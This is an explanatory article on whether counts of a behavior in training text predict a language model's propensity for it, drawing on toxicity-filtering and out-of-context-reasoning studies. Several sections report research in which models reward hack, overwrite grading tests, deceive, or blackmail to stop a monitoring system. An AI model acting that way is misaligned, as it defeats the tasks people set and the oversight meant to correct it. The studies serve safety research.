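# How the frequency of a behavior in training text relates to a language model's propensity to produce it

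## What a frequency count measures and what a propensity is

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Much of the text comes from the internet, so it shows people insulting one another, lying and cheating, and it includes plenty of fiction in which a machine turns against its makers. People who work on AI safety want to know how far the amount of such text determines what the finished model will do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer who could predict a model's behavior by counting passages could fix the text before spending that money.

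The frequency of a behavior is how often it appears in the training text, expressed as a number of documents or a share of the total. A model's propensity is the probability that it produces the behavior over a stated set of prompts. The way models learn explains both why it is easy to infer one from the other and where that inference goes wrong.

### How developers train a model

A model handles text as tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. For any run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) uses the example "The food was", after which a model might assign high probabilities to "delicious",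 "expensive" and "bland". To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

Pretraining is the first and largest phase. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of general text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. Midtraining is a shorter phase on selected text, often heavy on code, mathematics and worked instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term lacks a standard definition. These two phases produce a base model, which continues documents of all kinds but has had no dedicated training as an assistant.

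Post-training takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text is example conversations or other chosen material. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training rewards the good ones and penalizes the bad. The reward may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check.

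The Allen Institute for AI published all of the data for its Olmo 3 family of models, which gives a sense of the relative sizes of the training phases. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining. The models then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to learn to handle long documents before post-training began. The phases overlap in content, because the midtraining text already included instructions and reasoning traces, which the developers added to prepare for post-training.

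Ettinger and colleagues' data also shows that even a plain count can be misleading. They gathered and cleaned a pool of some 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, but the mix they used had about 6 trillion, and a mix may repeat some documents. Searching the pool for insults therefore doesn't show how many insulting passages the model was trained on or how many times each was repeated. At this scale no person reads the passages, so the count usually depends on which ones an automatic classifier labels as insults.

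### Why training favors conditional frequencies

The quantity that pretraining pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. At each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and training lowers the average. Suppose that a certain continuation follows a certain context in a share q of cases, and that the model gives it probability p. Ignoring differences among all the other continuations, the average loss in that context is

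−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The average loss is smallest when p equals q. Setting p too low raises the loss sharply when the continuation appears, and setting it too high raises the loss when it doesn't. Saunshi and colleagues state the general result that the loss has a single minimum, where the model's probabilities match the true distribution of next words in every context that the text contains. This follows because the average loss in each context equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the two distributions that is zero only when they match.

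The loss rewards a model for matching a behavior's conditional frequency, meaning how often the behavior appears among passages of one kind, rather than how common it is across the text as a whole.

| Kind of passage | Passages | With an insult | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels | 20,000 | 9,000 | 45% |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| All text | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

A model that fits this text well produces an insult about 45% of the time when the prompt looks like the start of a quarrel, and about 0.1% of the time otherwise. It need not produce insults at a rate of 1% on any prompt. A model that predicted 1% everywhere would do worse in training. If we treat "insult or no insult" as one prediction per passage, its average loss is about 0.056 (in natural logarithms), against about 0.022 for a model that distinguishes quarrels from other passages.

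The model's insult rate is again 1% if prompts are drawn in the same proportions as the text, with one quarrel in every fifty. Real uses rarely have that mix. The same model insults about 23% of the time on a test set that is half quarrels, and 0.1% of the time in a recipe service where nobody quarrels.

If we add another 20,000 quarrels to the text, with 9,000 insults among them, the count rises from 10,000 to 19,000, but both conditional frequencies stay the same, and so does a well-fitted model's behavior on any given prompt. The behavior can also change while the count stays fixed. Suppose that 1,000 of the passages outside the quarrels in the original text are polite replies by an AI assistant. If we turn 500 of these into insults and take 500 insults out of the quarrels, the total is still 10,000 and the rate in quarrels falls only to 42.5%, but a model that learns the pattern now insults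 in half of its replies as an assistant.

### How closely real models follow the frequencies

All of this describes an ideal model. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that no one can expect to reach the minimum in practice, and their result covers only contexts that occur in the text. Most prompts of any length have never occurred word for word, so the model has to extrapolate from contexts that resemble the new one. Neither the mathematics nor the table determines which contexts those will be. For example, a model might treat an angry message to a chatbot like a quarrel or like a customer service exchange. Much of the difficulty in forecasting a model's behavior comes from not knowing which contexts it will extrapolate from.

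The training loss is computed on tokens, but a behavior such as insulting someone can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' probabilities are accurate for whole classes of output. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. Then they checked whether the most common answer was right about as often as the samples agreed on it, for example about 70% of the time on questions where 70% of the samples agreed. Across more than 650 evaluations of models from several families, nearly all the base models met this standard when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters.

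Their explanation again rests on the loss. If a model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from that whole class of answers would lower the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements. The questions were trivia and mathematics, so applying the result to insults is an extrapolation. It seems a fair one, since the theory allows any grouping of outputs as long as the model can predict, before it starts answering, which group its answer will fall into. When the models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they could not predict this, and their probabilities no longer matched their accuracy.

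A rate that holds for the first sentence of a reply may also not hold for the tenth paragraph. In training, the model predicts each next token from real text, but in use it continues its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the randomness of generated text matches the training loss at first, then rises as the text gets longer.

In post-training, supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but favors the frequencies of the example conversations. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning use other objectives, which don't specifically train a model to match the frequencies of any text. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The probabilities were fairly close to correct for the base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning, but far off for the version that had also gone through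 preference optimization.

### What a propensity is

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the basic distinction informally: a capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. To set a tendency beside a frequency, we need a number. Fix a set of prompts and decide how much weight each one gets. For each prompt x, take the probability that the model's output shows the behavior, and average:

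propensity = sum over x of weight(x) × P(output shows the behavior | x).

A propensity is defined relative to a set of prompts. The model in the insult example has a propensity of 45%, 23%, 1% or 0.1%, depending on which set we choose, and none of these is its real propensity to insult. A good statement of a propensity therefore specifies the prompts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how often models choose a misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown, over 4,174 two-option questions. They asked each question in eight formats, using four variations in layout and wording with the options in either order, so that an effect of formatting would not be mistaken for a tendency.

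Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that a rate is the wrong sort of number because it shifts with the mixture of situations in the test. They treat a propensity as a position on a scale, and estimate it from tasks that a system gets right only if it has neither too much nor too little of the trait. In one example, the system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, and both a reckless system and an overcautious one will miss it. Positions estimated on one benchmark did predict behavior on other tasks, which supports the method, but the traits were fairly mild (risk aversion, a preference for red over blue) and the researchers had used prompts to push the models toward one end or the other. A probability has the advantage of being in the same units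 as a frequency, so the two can be compared directly.

Propensity differs from capability. A model may be able to write a wounding insult but almost never do so unasked. A model may also score low on a harmful behavior only because it is too weak to carry it out, and a stronger model with the same leanings would score higher.

Knowledge of a behavior is distinct from both its frequency in training text and the model's propensity to produce it. A model that flags abusive messages, or explains to a user why a remark hurt, needs to have learned what insults look like. It can learn this from text without becoming any ruder.

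A single output does not reveal a propensity either. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in day-month format, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong. Each reply shows only that the model can produce that date. Together they hint at a strong propensity to guess and a weak one to give any particular date, but estimating either would take many more attempts, on many more people's birthdays.

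### The frequency thesis

The frequency thesis is the claim that the more often a behavior appears in training text, the more the trained model will tend to produce it. Tice and colleagues set out to test a version of it for AI systems, in which models may pick up matching tendencies if most descriptions of AI in the training text are negative. The argument for the frequency thesis has four premises.

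1. A count measures how much of the text shows the behavior. This is false if the counting rule catches other things, such as every passage with a swear word in it, or misses insults in polite language.
2. Text that shows the behavior pushes the model to produce it. This is false if some of that text has no such effect, or has the opposite one.
3. The push grows with the count. This is false if extra text adds nothing once there is enough, or if its effect depends on where it appears.
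4. The push reaches the assistant and survives post-training. This is false if what the model learns about other speakers stays with those speakers, or if post-training wipes it out.

Therefore the count predicts the propensity.

The conclusion can be read in two ways. The stronger reading, that a behavior making up 1% of the text will make up 1% of the outputs, fails on arithmetic alone, as the insult example shows. The weaker reading is that a model trained on text with more of a behavior will have a higher propensity for it than a model trained on text with less. The 20,000 extra quarrels are a counterexample to this too, but only because they left the conditional frequencies unchanged. When additional insults also raise the share of insults in the contexts that matter, count and propensity can rise together.

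For a chatbot, the context that matters is a conversation with an AI assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how developers can get rough assistance from a base model without post-training, by giving it a transcript in which helpful replies are the most likely continuation. The assistant in that transcript is one of the many characters, or personas, whose behavior the model has learned to predict. A count over all the training text covers all of those characters, as well as a lot of text with no character in it.

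A false premise would make the argument fail, but its conclusion could still be true. Text with more insults overall may well have more of them in most contexts, including assistant replies. The count would then predict propensity reasonably well even though it was never the cause. A correlation across models can therefore support using a count as a rough indicator without settling whether the counted text causes the propensity.

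## Text that depicts a behavior and text that endorses it

A threat can appear in an angry email, in the record of the trial that followed, or in a leaflet advising people who receive threats, and a count of threats may well include all of these. The first two premises of the frequency thesis are that a count measures how much text shows a behavior, and that such text makes a model more likely to produce the behavior. Neither premise distinguishes between these kinds of text.

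Depiction covers any text that shows, reports or discusses a behavior, whatever attitude the writer takes. Endorsement is narrower: the writer presents the behavior as good, normal or something to imitate. A demonstration is text in which the speaker performs the behavior. Take insults:

| What the writer does | Example | Contains "idiot" | Attitude to insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates | "You're an idiot." | Yes | Unstated |
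| Recommends | "If a colleague questions you, belittle him in front of everyone." | No | Approving |
| Reports | "The senator called the reporter an idiot." | Yes | Unstated |
| Condemns | "No child should have to hear 'idiot' from a teacher." | Yes | Disapproving |
| Portrays in fiction | "'Idiot,' the captain hissed, and the boy flinched." | Yes | Left to the reader |
| Quotes as a word | "'Idiot' comes from a Greek word for a private person." | Yes | None |

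A search for "idiot" finds five of the six passages, including the one that condemns insults. It misses the only passage that recommends them.

Philosophers of language draw a related distinction between using a word and mentioning it. In an example from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" and "Dan said 'Bananas'" mention it. The distinction matters for counterspeech, in which people answer hateful or false claims and often have to repeat them. In one pair from the paper's data, a poster calls feminism a divisive force in society, and a reply with most of the same key words argues that anyone who has read only feminism's detractors will come to believe that.

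A mention isn't always innocent, because people can hide their own intentions behind someone else's words, as Gligorić and colleagues point out. A writer can also endorse a behavior without using or mentioning any of its usual vocabulary, as in the advice to belittle a colleague.

Some texts fit several of these categories at once. A court record that quotes a defendant's slur verbatim mentions the slur without endorsing it, but a model that learns to predict the record still has to predict the slur. Similarly, a novelist may plainly disapprove of a villain and still write many pages of convincing threats and lies for the character. Both texts demonstrate a behavior in a context that doesn't endorse it. A model that matched conditional frequencies perfectly would produce the slurs only in testimony and the threats only in the villain's dialogue.

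A moderation manual exists to stop abuse, yet it may contain more abusive sentences per page than most forums because it lists examples of what to delete. A research paper on deceptive AI is a harder case because it describes deception as a danger but also states as fact that AI models deceive people under certain conditions. A model might come to apply that claim to itself, a possibility that Tice and colleagues set out to test. If the paper has an appendix of transcripts, it also contains demonstrations of deception by an AI assistant.

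### How researchers count a behavior

The simplest filtering method is a word list. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Safer Pretraining* that C4 and FineWeb, two large collections of web pages used for pretraining, leave out pages containing certain hateful or sexual keywords. They object that keywords can't separate harmful intent from useful discussion. For instance, an article on preventing suicide will contain "self-harm".

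Another common method is the Perspective API, an online service that scores comments for toxicity and for narrower traits such as insults or attacks on someone's identity. Jigsaw developed it with another Google team and has also released about 2 million public comments with toxicity labels, the kind of data used to train such classifiers. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, after which researchers can't use it to repeat earlier counts.

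A trained classifier can in principle learn more than vocabulary, but vocabulary is the easiest clue because hateful comments contain certain words far more often than other comments do. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, showed how much the detectors of the time relied on vocabulary. They did badly on slurs that a group had reclaimed for itself, on counterspeech and on negated hate. One of the harmless test sentences, reproduced in *Checking HateCheck* (2022), is "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", where [IDENTITY] stands for the name of a group.

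Gligorić and colleagues measured the problem on replies that experts had written to hateful posts. Perspective, which scores toxicity, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful posts. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% and missed 20%. It seemed to do worse on replies with quotation marks, even though human readers take these as a sign that the words are someone else's. It flagged 29% of those replies and 7% of the rest, but few replies had quotation marks and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers explained the difference between use and mention in the prompt, gave examples and had GPT-4 reason step by step, it flagged under 2% of the replies and caught nearly as many hateful posts as before.

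Models newer than GPT-4 still have this difficulty. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets and found that neither Perspective nor GPT-5.1 could reliably identify the hateful ones. Most false alarms were profane or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group, while others quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it.

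Such errors distort a count more when the behavior is rare. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 tweets, it would flag 232 of the 290 hateful ones and 997 that are not hateful, giving a count of 1,229, more than four times the true number.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions of hate speech and broke them into 14 elements, such as whether hate can be implicit. Changing the definition in the prompt changed how well language models classified text, and the effect differed from model to model.

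An inflated count could still show which of two collections has more of a behavior, provided that the errors inflate both to the same degree. Mendu and colleagues found a case where they would not. They sorted web pages by intent as well as topic. A "topical" page discusses something harmful without promoting it, as a news report or an academic analysis does, while a "toxic" page promotes the harm or is explicitly harmful itself. They wrote instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply these labels and ran it on a million pages from each of three collections. For hate and violence, the shares were:

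| Collection | Toxic | Topical | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (mostly unfiltered) | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

C4 has more than twice as much text about hate and violence as Common Crawl, but nearly the same share of toxic text. The difference comes from pages that discuss these subjects, because the filtered collections have proportionally more news, law and health pages and fewer shopping sites. Filtering these collections by topic would therefore mostly remove discussion. Mendu and colleagues cite a warning by Longpre and colleagues that indiscriminate filtering may even make a model's output more toxic.

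Labeling by intent also produces errors. On 491 pages that two specialists had labeled by hand, 87% of the pages that GPT-4o marked as toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of all the toxic pages. Perspective's figures were 80% and 51%, although the test included kinds of harm that it was never designed to detect. For hate and violence alone, GPT-4o's figures fell to 73% and 61% because of pages that simply reported someone's hateful statements. An intent label also doesn't show whether a page includes the behavior, since a news story that prints a slur and one that paraphrases it are both labeled topical.

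### What models learn from descriptions

Premise 2 is easiest to accept for demonstrations, since learning to predict an insult word for word is close to learning to produce one. It is less obvious for descriptions, such as text that says the model is rude, but work on out-of-context reasoning has found that these can also make a model behave as described. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines the term as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when the reasoning doesn't appear in the model's context (the prompt and whatever the model has written so far). For example, a model may name the writer who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born without first writing down the year, presumably by combining two facts internally.

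Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) made the idea well known with an experiment in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Albatross answers incorrectly. The researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of these habits, without any example of Pangolin answering a question. Then they asked the model an ordinary question in English under Pangolin's name and checked whether it replied in German.

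With 300 identical copies of each description, the model behaved correctly at most 6% of the time across the seven chatbots, a rate the researchers could not distinguish from an untrained model's 2%. With 300 different paraphrases, the rate reached 17%, although the number of documents was the same.

In a harder version, the prompt named only the fictional company behind the chatbot. The model had to connect "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with the separate fact about German, and the best average was 9%. Recalling a description was much easier than acting on it, and even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does.

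Berglund and colleagues also tested whether it matters who makes a claim. Two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot, and other training text backed up one source more often than the other. When the more reliable source was right 75% of the time, the model repeated that source's description for 92% of new chatbots. Models can learn to discount an unreliable speaker, at least when they only need to recall a claim and the training text contains evidence about who is right.

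Descriptions of a behavior have less effect when demonstrations contradict them. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained a Llama 2 chat model on conversations in which the assistant always refused medical questions, along with statements that it should answer questions about certain body parts. The statements raised the log-odds of an answer about those parts by 0.58. The researchers describe this as a rise from a 1% chance to 3%, though an increase of 0.58 would raise a 1% chance to slightly under 2%. The model still refused nearly every time. Two other tasks also showed small but consistent effects.

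### Two sets of documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used it to separate what a text claims from what it is about. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents in the style of ordinary pretraining text, neither of which included demonstrations of reward hacking. In one set, Claude cares above all about its reward and always hacks when it can. In the other, Claude tries to do what users intend and never hacks. Words related to reward hacking and machine learning were about equally frequent in both sets, so a keyword count could not have distinguished them.

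The researchers then continued training several base models on one set or the other, a method known as synthetic document fine-tuning. They used an internal series of models of different sizes, the largest called XL, and a separate model from the small Haiku line. The test tasks offered some temptation to cheat. One asked for a persuasive review of a phone, where exaggeration would make the result look better. Each prompt included a few honest sample responses. Before responding, the models reasoned in a scratchpad that they were told no overseer would see. A language model then judged whether each response was a reward hack and whether the scratchpad contained reasoning about how to maximize reward.

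| Model and measure | Before | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL: reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reward hacking generally became more common after training on the "always" documents and less common after training on the "never" documents. The decrease is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts, because the "never" documents added about 92 million tokens of text on the subject. Two models were exceptions. The "always" documents did not raise reward hacking in model L, and the researchers could not explain why. Model S did not reward hack less after training on the "never" documents, perhaps because it already struggled with the tasks and went off topic in 10–15% of its responses.

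In XL, however, reward-seeking reasoning rose more than fourfold after training on documents in which Claude never hacks. Hu and colleagues trace this to one of the claims behind the "never" set, that following the user's intent is the most efficient way to maximize reward. A model could learn from this claim both that hacking is wrong and that reward is worth thinking about, so text that denies one behavior can still teach a related habit through its assumptions.

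Much of the effect did not last. After initial light training that rewarded only correct formatting, the version of Haiku with the "always" documents flattered users' political views more often and was more deceptive. In a Python exercise, it tried to overwrite the grading test in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for the version without documents. More realistic post-training brought test overwriting down to about zero. It also removed the rise in deception, except in one variant where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5%, up from 0.1%. Reward hacking remained slightly higher after the "always" documents under every type of post-training, though some of these gaps may be chance. After the "never" documents, it remained lower after reinforcement learning but not after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers expect that a full pipeline, which uses both, would erase more of the effect.

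Hu and colleagues present these results as preliminary. The "always" set had 150 million tokens, and they trained the models on each set three times at the end of pretraining, which made the claims far more prominent than they would be in ordinary web text. The "always" set was also larger and included three extra claims linking reward-seeking to hacking, so the two sets weren't exact opposites. The difference in size probably mattered little, since most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. The base rates are also low. The fall from 4.7% to 3.5% is about one response in 80, and some criteria, such as whether a text used pretentious language, were loose enough for an innocent response to meet them.

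### Condemnation that contains the behavior

The "never" documents expressed disapproval of reward hacking but contained no examples of it. Court records and moderation manuals include the words they disapprove of, and in such texts disapproval may do much less to keep a model from learning the behavior. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained a small Llama model on computer code with security flaws. Some versions of the training text presented the code as correct, and others put it under warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Before training, 17% of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests had security flaws. This rose to 83% after training on the code presented as correct and to 77% after training on the code with warnings. Training on descriptions of the flaws without any code raised it to 33%, and training on passing references in fiction and news raised it to 23%.

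The model trained on warnings attached a warning to every answer. It had learned to produce the warning and the bad code together, and it did so for people who had asked for neither. All the percentages are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests only about 30 answers per version. With so few answers, the similar results of 77% and 83% could hide a real difference, and 23% is not clearly higher than 17%. The gap between warned-against code and plain description is too large to attribute to chance, but it comes from one model and one kind of text. The training examples also resembled the test requests far more closely than a court record resembles a conversation with a chatbot.

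*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) supports the same conclusion. To try to reduce misalignment, the researchers wrote documents in which an AI assistant behaves badly only in a special mode. Documents that included examples of the bad behavior worked better than documents that only described it, though the descriptions also had some effect.

Training on text that endorses a behavior can also have effects that the text doesn't suggest. Models that learn to reward hack often start misbehaving in other ways, and Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, hoped to prevent this by presenting reward hacking as acceptable. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents in which hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and learned to hack sooner when later training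 rewarded it. Both results fit premise 2. But the model also did worse on tests of other misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system, than models that had learned to hack without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misconduct. When they instead put the same permission in the prompt during the later training, other misconduct hardly increased.

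## What filtering toxic text does to writing it and to recognizing it

Developers can try to make a model less insulting by removing insults from its training text, either with a word list, as the developers of the web collection C4 did, or with a classifier. In a more recent example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual and other unsuitable content from the pretraining text. The language these filters look for is usually called toxic. The term covers rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language, which in practice means whatever the classifier scores as toxic.

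Filtering toxic text out of training data can affect both a model's propensity to write such text and its ability to recognize it in other people's writing. A model needs that ability to screen comments for a website.

A single document can teach a model both to write toxic text and to recognize it, so a filter that deletes the document removes training for both. Suppose a forum thread contains an insult, followed by the reply "There's no need to talk to her like that." Learning to predict the insult makes the model better at producing insults, while learning to predict the reply requires it to recognize that the previous post was insulting.

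### Filtering C4 and the Pile

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text, some of which varied in how much toxic text they contained. The selections came from two public datasets: a version of C4 that kept the pages with obscenities, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, computer code, medical papers and court filings.

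They used the Perspective API to score each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic. Then they removed every document that scored above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, and trained a new model on the rest. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents.

To measure writing, they gave the models openings of web texts, some toxic and some harmless, and sampled 25 continuations of each. They calculated the share of prompts that led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher. This share is much higher than the chance that any one continuation is toxic. For another set of prompts that mentioned gender, race or religion, they reported the average share of toxic continuations, which is a propensity in the ordinary sense.

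To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labeled examples and tested it on four sets of texts from three collections. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, Toxigen covers subtle hostility toward minorities, and DynaHate covers hateful texts designed to be hard to detect. The score is the chance, in percent, that the model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. The last column of the table gives the average change in this score from the model trained on all of C4.

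| Removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic prompts: any toxic continuation in 25 | Harmless prompts: any toxic continuation in 25 | Identity prompts: share of toxic continuations | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 4.8% | +1.4% |
| Nothing | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 3.9% | – |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | 3.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 3.1% | −0.9% |
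| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 2.4% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 1.8% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% | −5.2% |

The strictest filter cut toxic writing by about half, averaged over the three measures, and the inverse filter raised it by 16%. On the Pile, the strictest filter cut toxic writing by 31% and recognition of toxic text by 2.7%. Base models thus wrote less toxic text when they saw less of it in pretraining, which is the direction the frequency thesis predicts. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports an effect in the same direction in models trained on C4 with increasing amounts of text from the forum 4chan.

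Toxic writing did not decline in proportion to the amount of toxic text removed. Removing the 2% of C4 with the highest Perspective toxicity scores made no measurable difference. Most of the decline came from removing documents with middling scores, many of which a human reader might not call toxic.

The ability to recognize toxic text fell much less than the ability to write it, and the size of the drop varied by test. Under the strictest filter, the score on Social Bias Frames fell from 91.2 to 89.4, while the score on the harder of the two DynaHate tests fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Some of the smaller changes could be noise, because Longpre and colleagues did only one training run per dataset. They also report two sets of figures for unfiltered C4, and the scores on Social Bias Frames differ by 1.9 points (91.2 and 93.1). But the average over the four tests is nearly the same in both sets,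 and it fell each time they tightened the filter on both C4 and the Pile, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone.

The effects of toxicity filtering probably don't come simply from having less text to learn from. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile with one kind of source left out at a time. Leaving out code and mathematics, 19% of the data, changed toxic writing and recognition by less than 1%. A toxicity filter that removed the same amount of text cut toxic writing by 27% and recognition by 1.6%.

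### The quality filter

Many developers also filter for quality. Longpre and colleagues tested a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models. It gives higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and isn't designed to find toxic text. The researchers removed between 9% and 54% of C4, starting with the lowest-scoring pages. Models trained on the remaining text answered questions better, and most of them recognized toxicity slightly better, by up to 1.8%. But their toxic writing rose by 7% to 11%.

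Books may be part of the explanation. In the Pile, they had the most profane, sexual and toxic content of any source, but they also scored high for quality. A novel can be well edited and still full of threats, so a filter that favors bookish prose could raise the share of toxic text. When Longpre and colleagues left out books, which removed 7% of the data, toxic writing fell by 6% and recognition of toxic text fell by 1.3%. Leaving out Wikipedia, which is also high in quality but has little profanity, raised toxic writing by 4%.

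This explanation has problems. Documents that the classifier rated high-quality and low-quality had nearly the same average toxicity scores, so the filter should have barely changed the share of toxic text. Removing the *highest*-quality quarter of C4 also raised toxic writing, by 10%. Longpre and colleagues concluded that a single quality score can't explain these results.

Some of the rise may not be real. For prompts about identity, the quality comparison puts the toxic share for unfiltered C4 at 3.4%, while the toxicity comparison puts it at 3.9%. Using the toxicity comparison's figures as the baseline reduces the largest rise from 11% to about 6%. A more capable model may also simply be better at keeping up the tone of a nasty prompt. If the effect is real, it is a problem for forecasting behavior by counting, because comparing the share of toxic pages before and after the quality filter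 would not have predicted it.

### Whether the models really became less toxic

The main experiment used Perspective both to select which documents to remove and to score what the models wrote. The models might therefore have learned to avoid text that Perspective rates as toxic, which isn't quite the same as avoiding toxic text.

One check is to choose the documents in some other way. Longpre and colleagues trained a model on C4 without the pages that contain listed obscenities, about 21% of the text, and toxic writing fell by 26%. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short "trigger phrases" that summed up views they wanted to remove, such as "Black people are inferior to white people." They placed a phrase after the opening of each web page and had a language model estimate how probable it was as a continuation.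 They removed pages where the probability was high, because those pages probably expressed similar views.

Perspective would not have flagged most of the pages this method removed, but the filter still lowered Perspective's scores for what the trained models wrote. The reported "maximum toxicity" was 0.93 for a 355-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, 0.88 after filtering with a word list alone, and 0.78 after filtering with both the word list and trigger phrases. The effect therefore doesn't depend on using Perspective as the filter, although Perspective was still used to score the output.

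In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. With toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 87% to 41%, and with harmless prompts it fell from 44% to 17%. They then asked people to rate samples from their models, including some that they had made less toxic by other methods. On average, the human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores.

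After strong filtering, human raters judged most of the texts with the highest Perspective toxicity scores to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Perspective therefore overstated how much toxicity remained, so these errors can't explain why its scores fell.

Welbl and colleagues' figures also allow a rough comparison of count and propensity. They cite an earlier estimate that 4.3% of the documents in the training text of GPT-2, an OpenAI model, were toxic, against 0.6% in C4. When the models wrote without any prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 33% for GPT-2 and 16% for the model trained on C4. If p is the chance that a single text is toxic, and the 25 attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is

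1 − (1 − p)^25.

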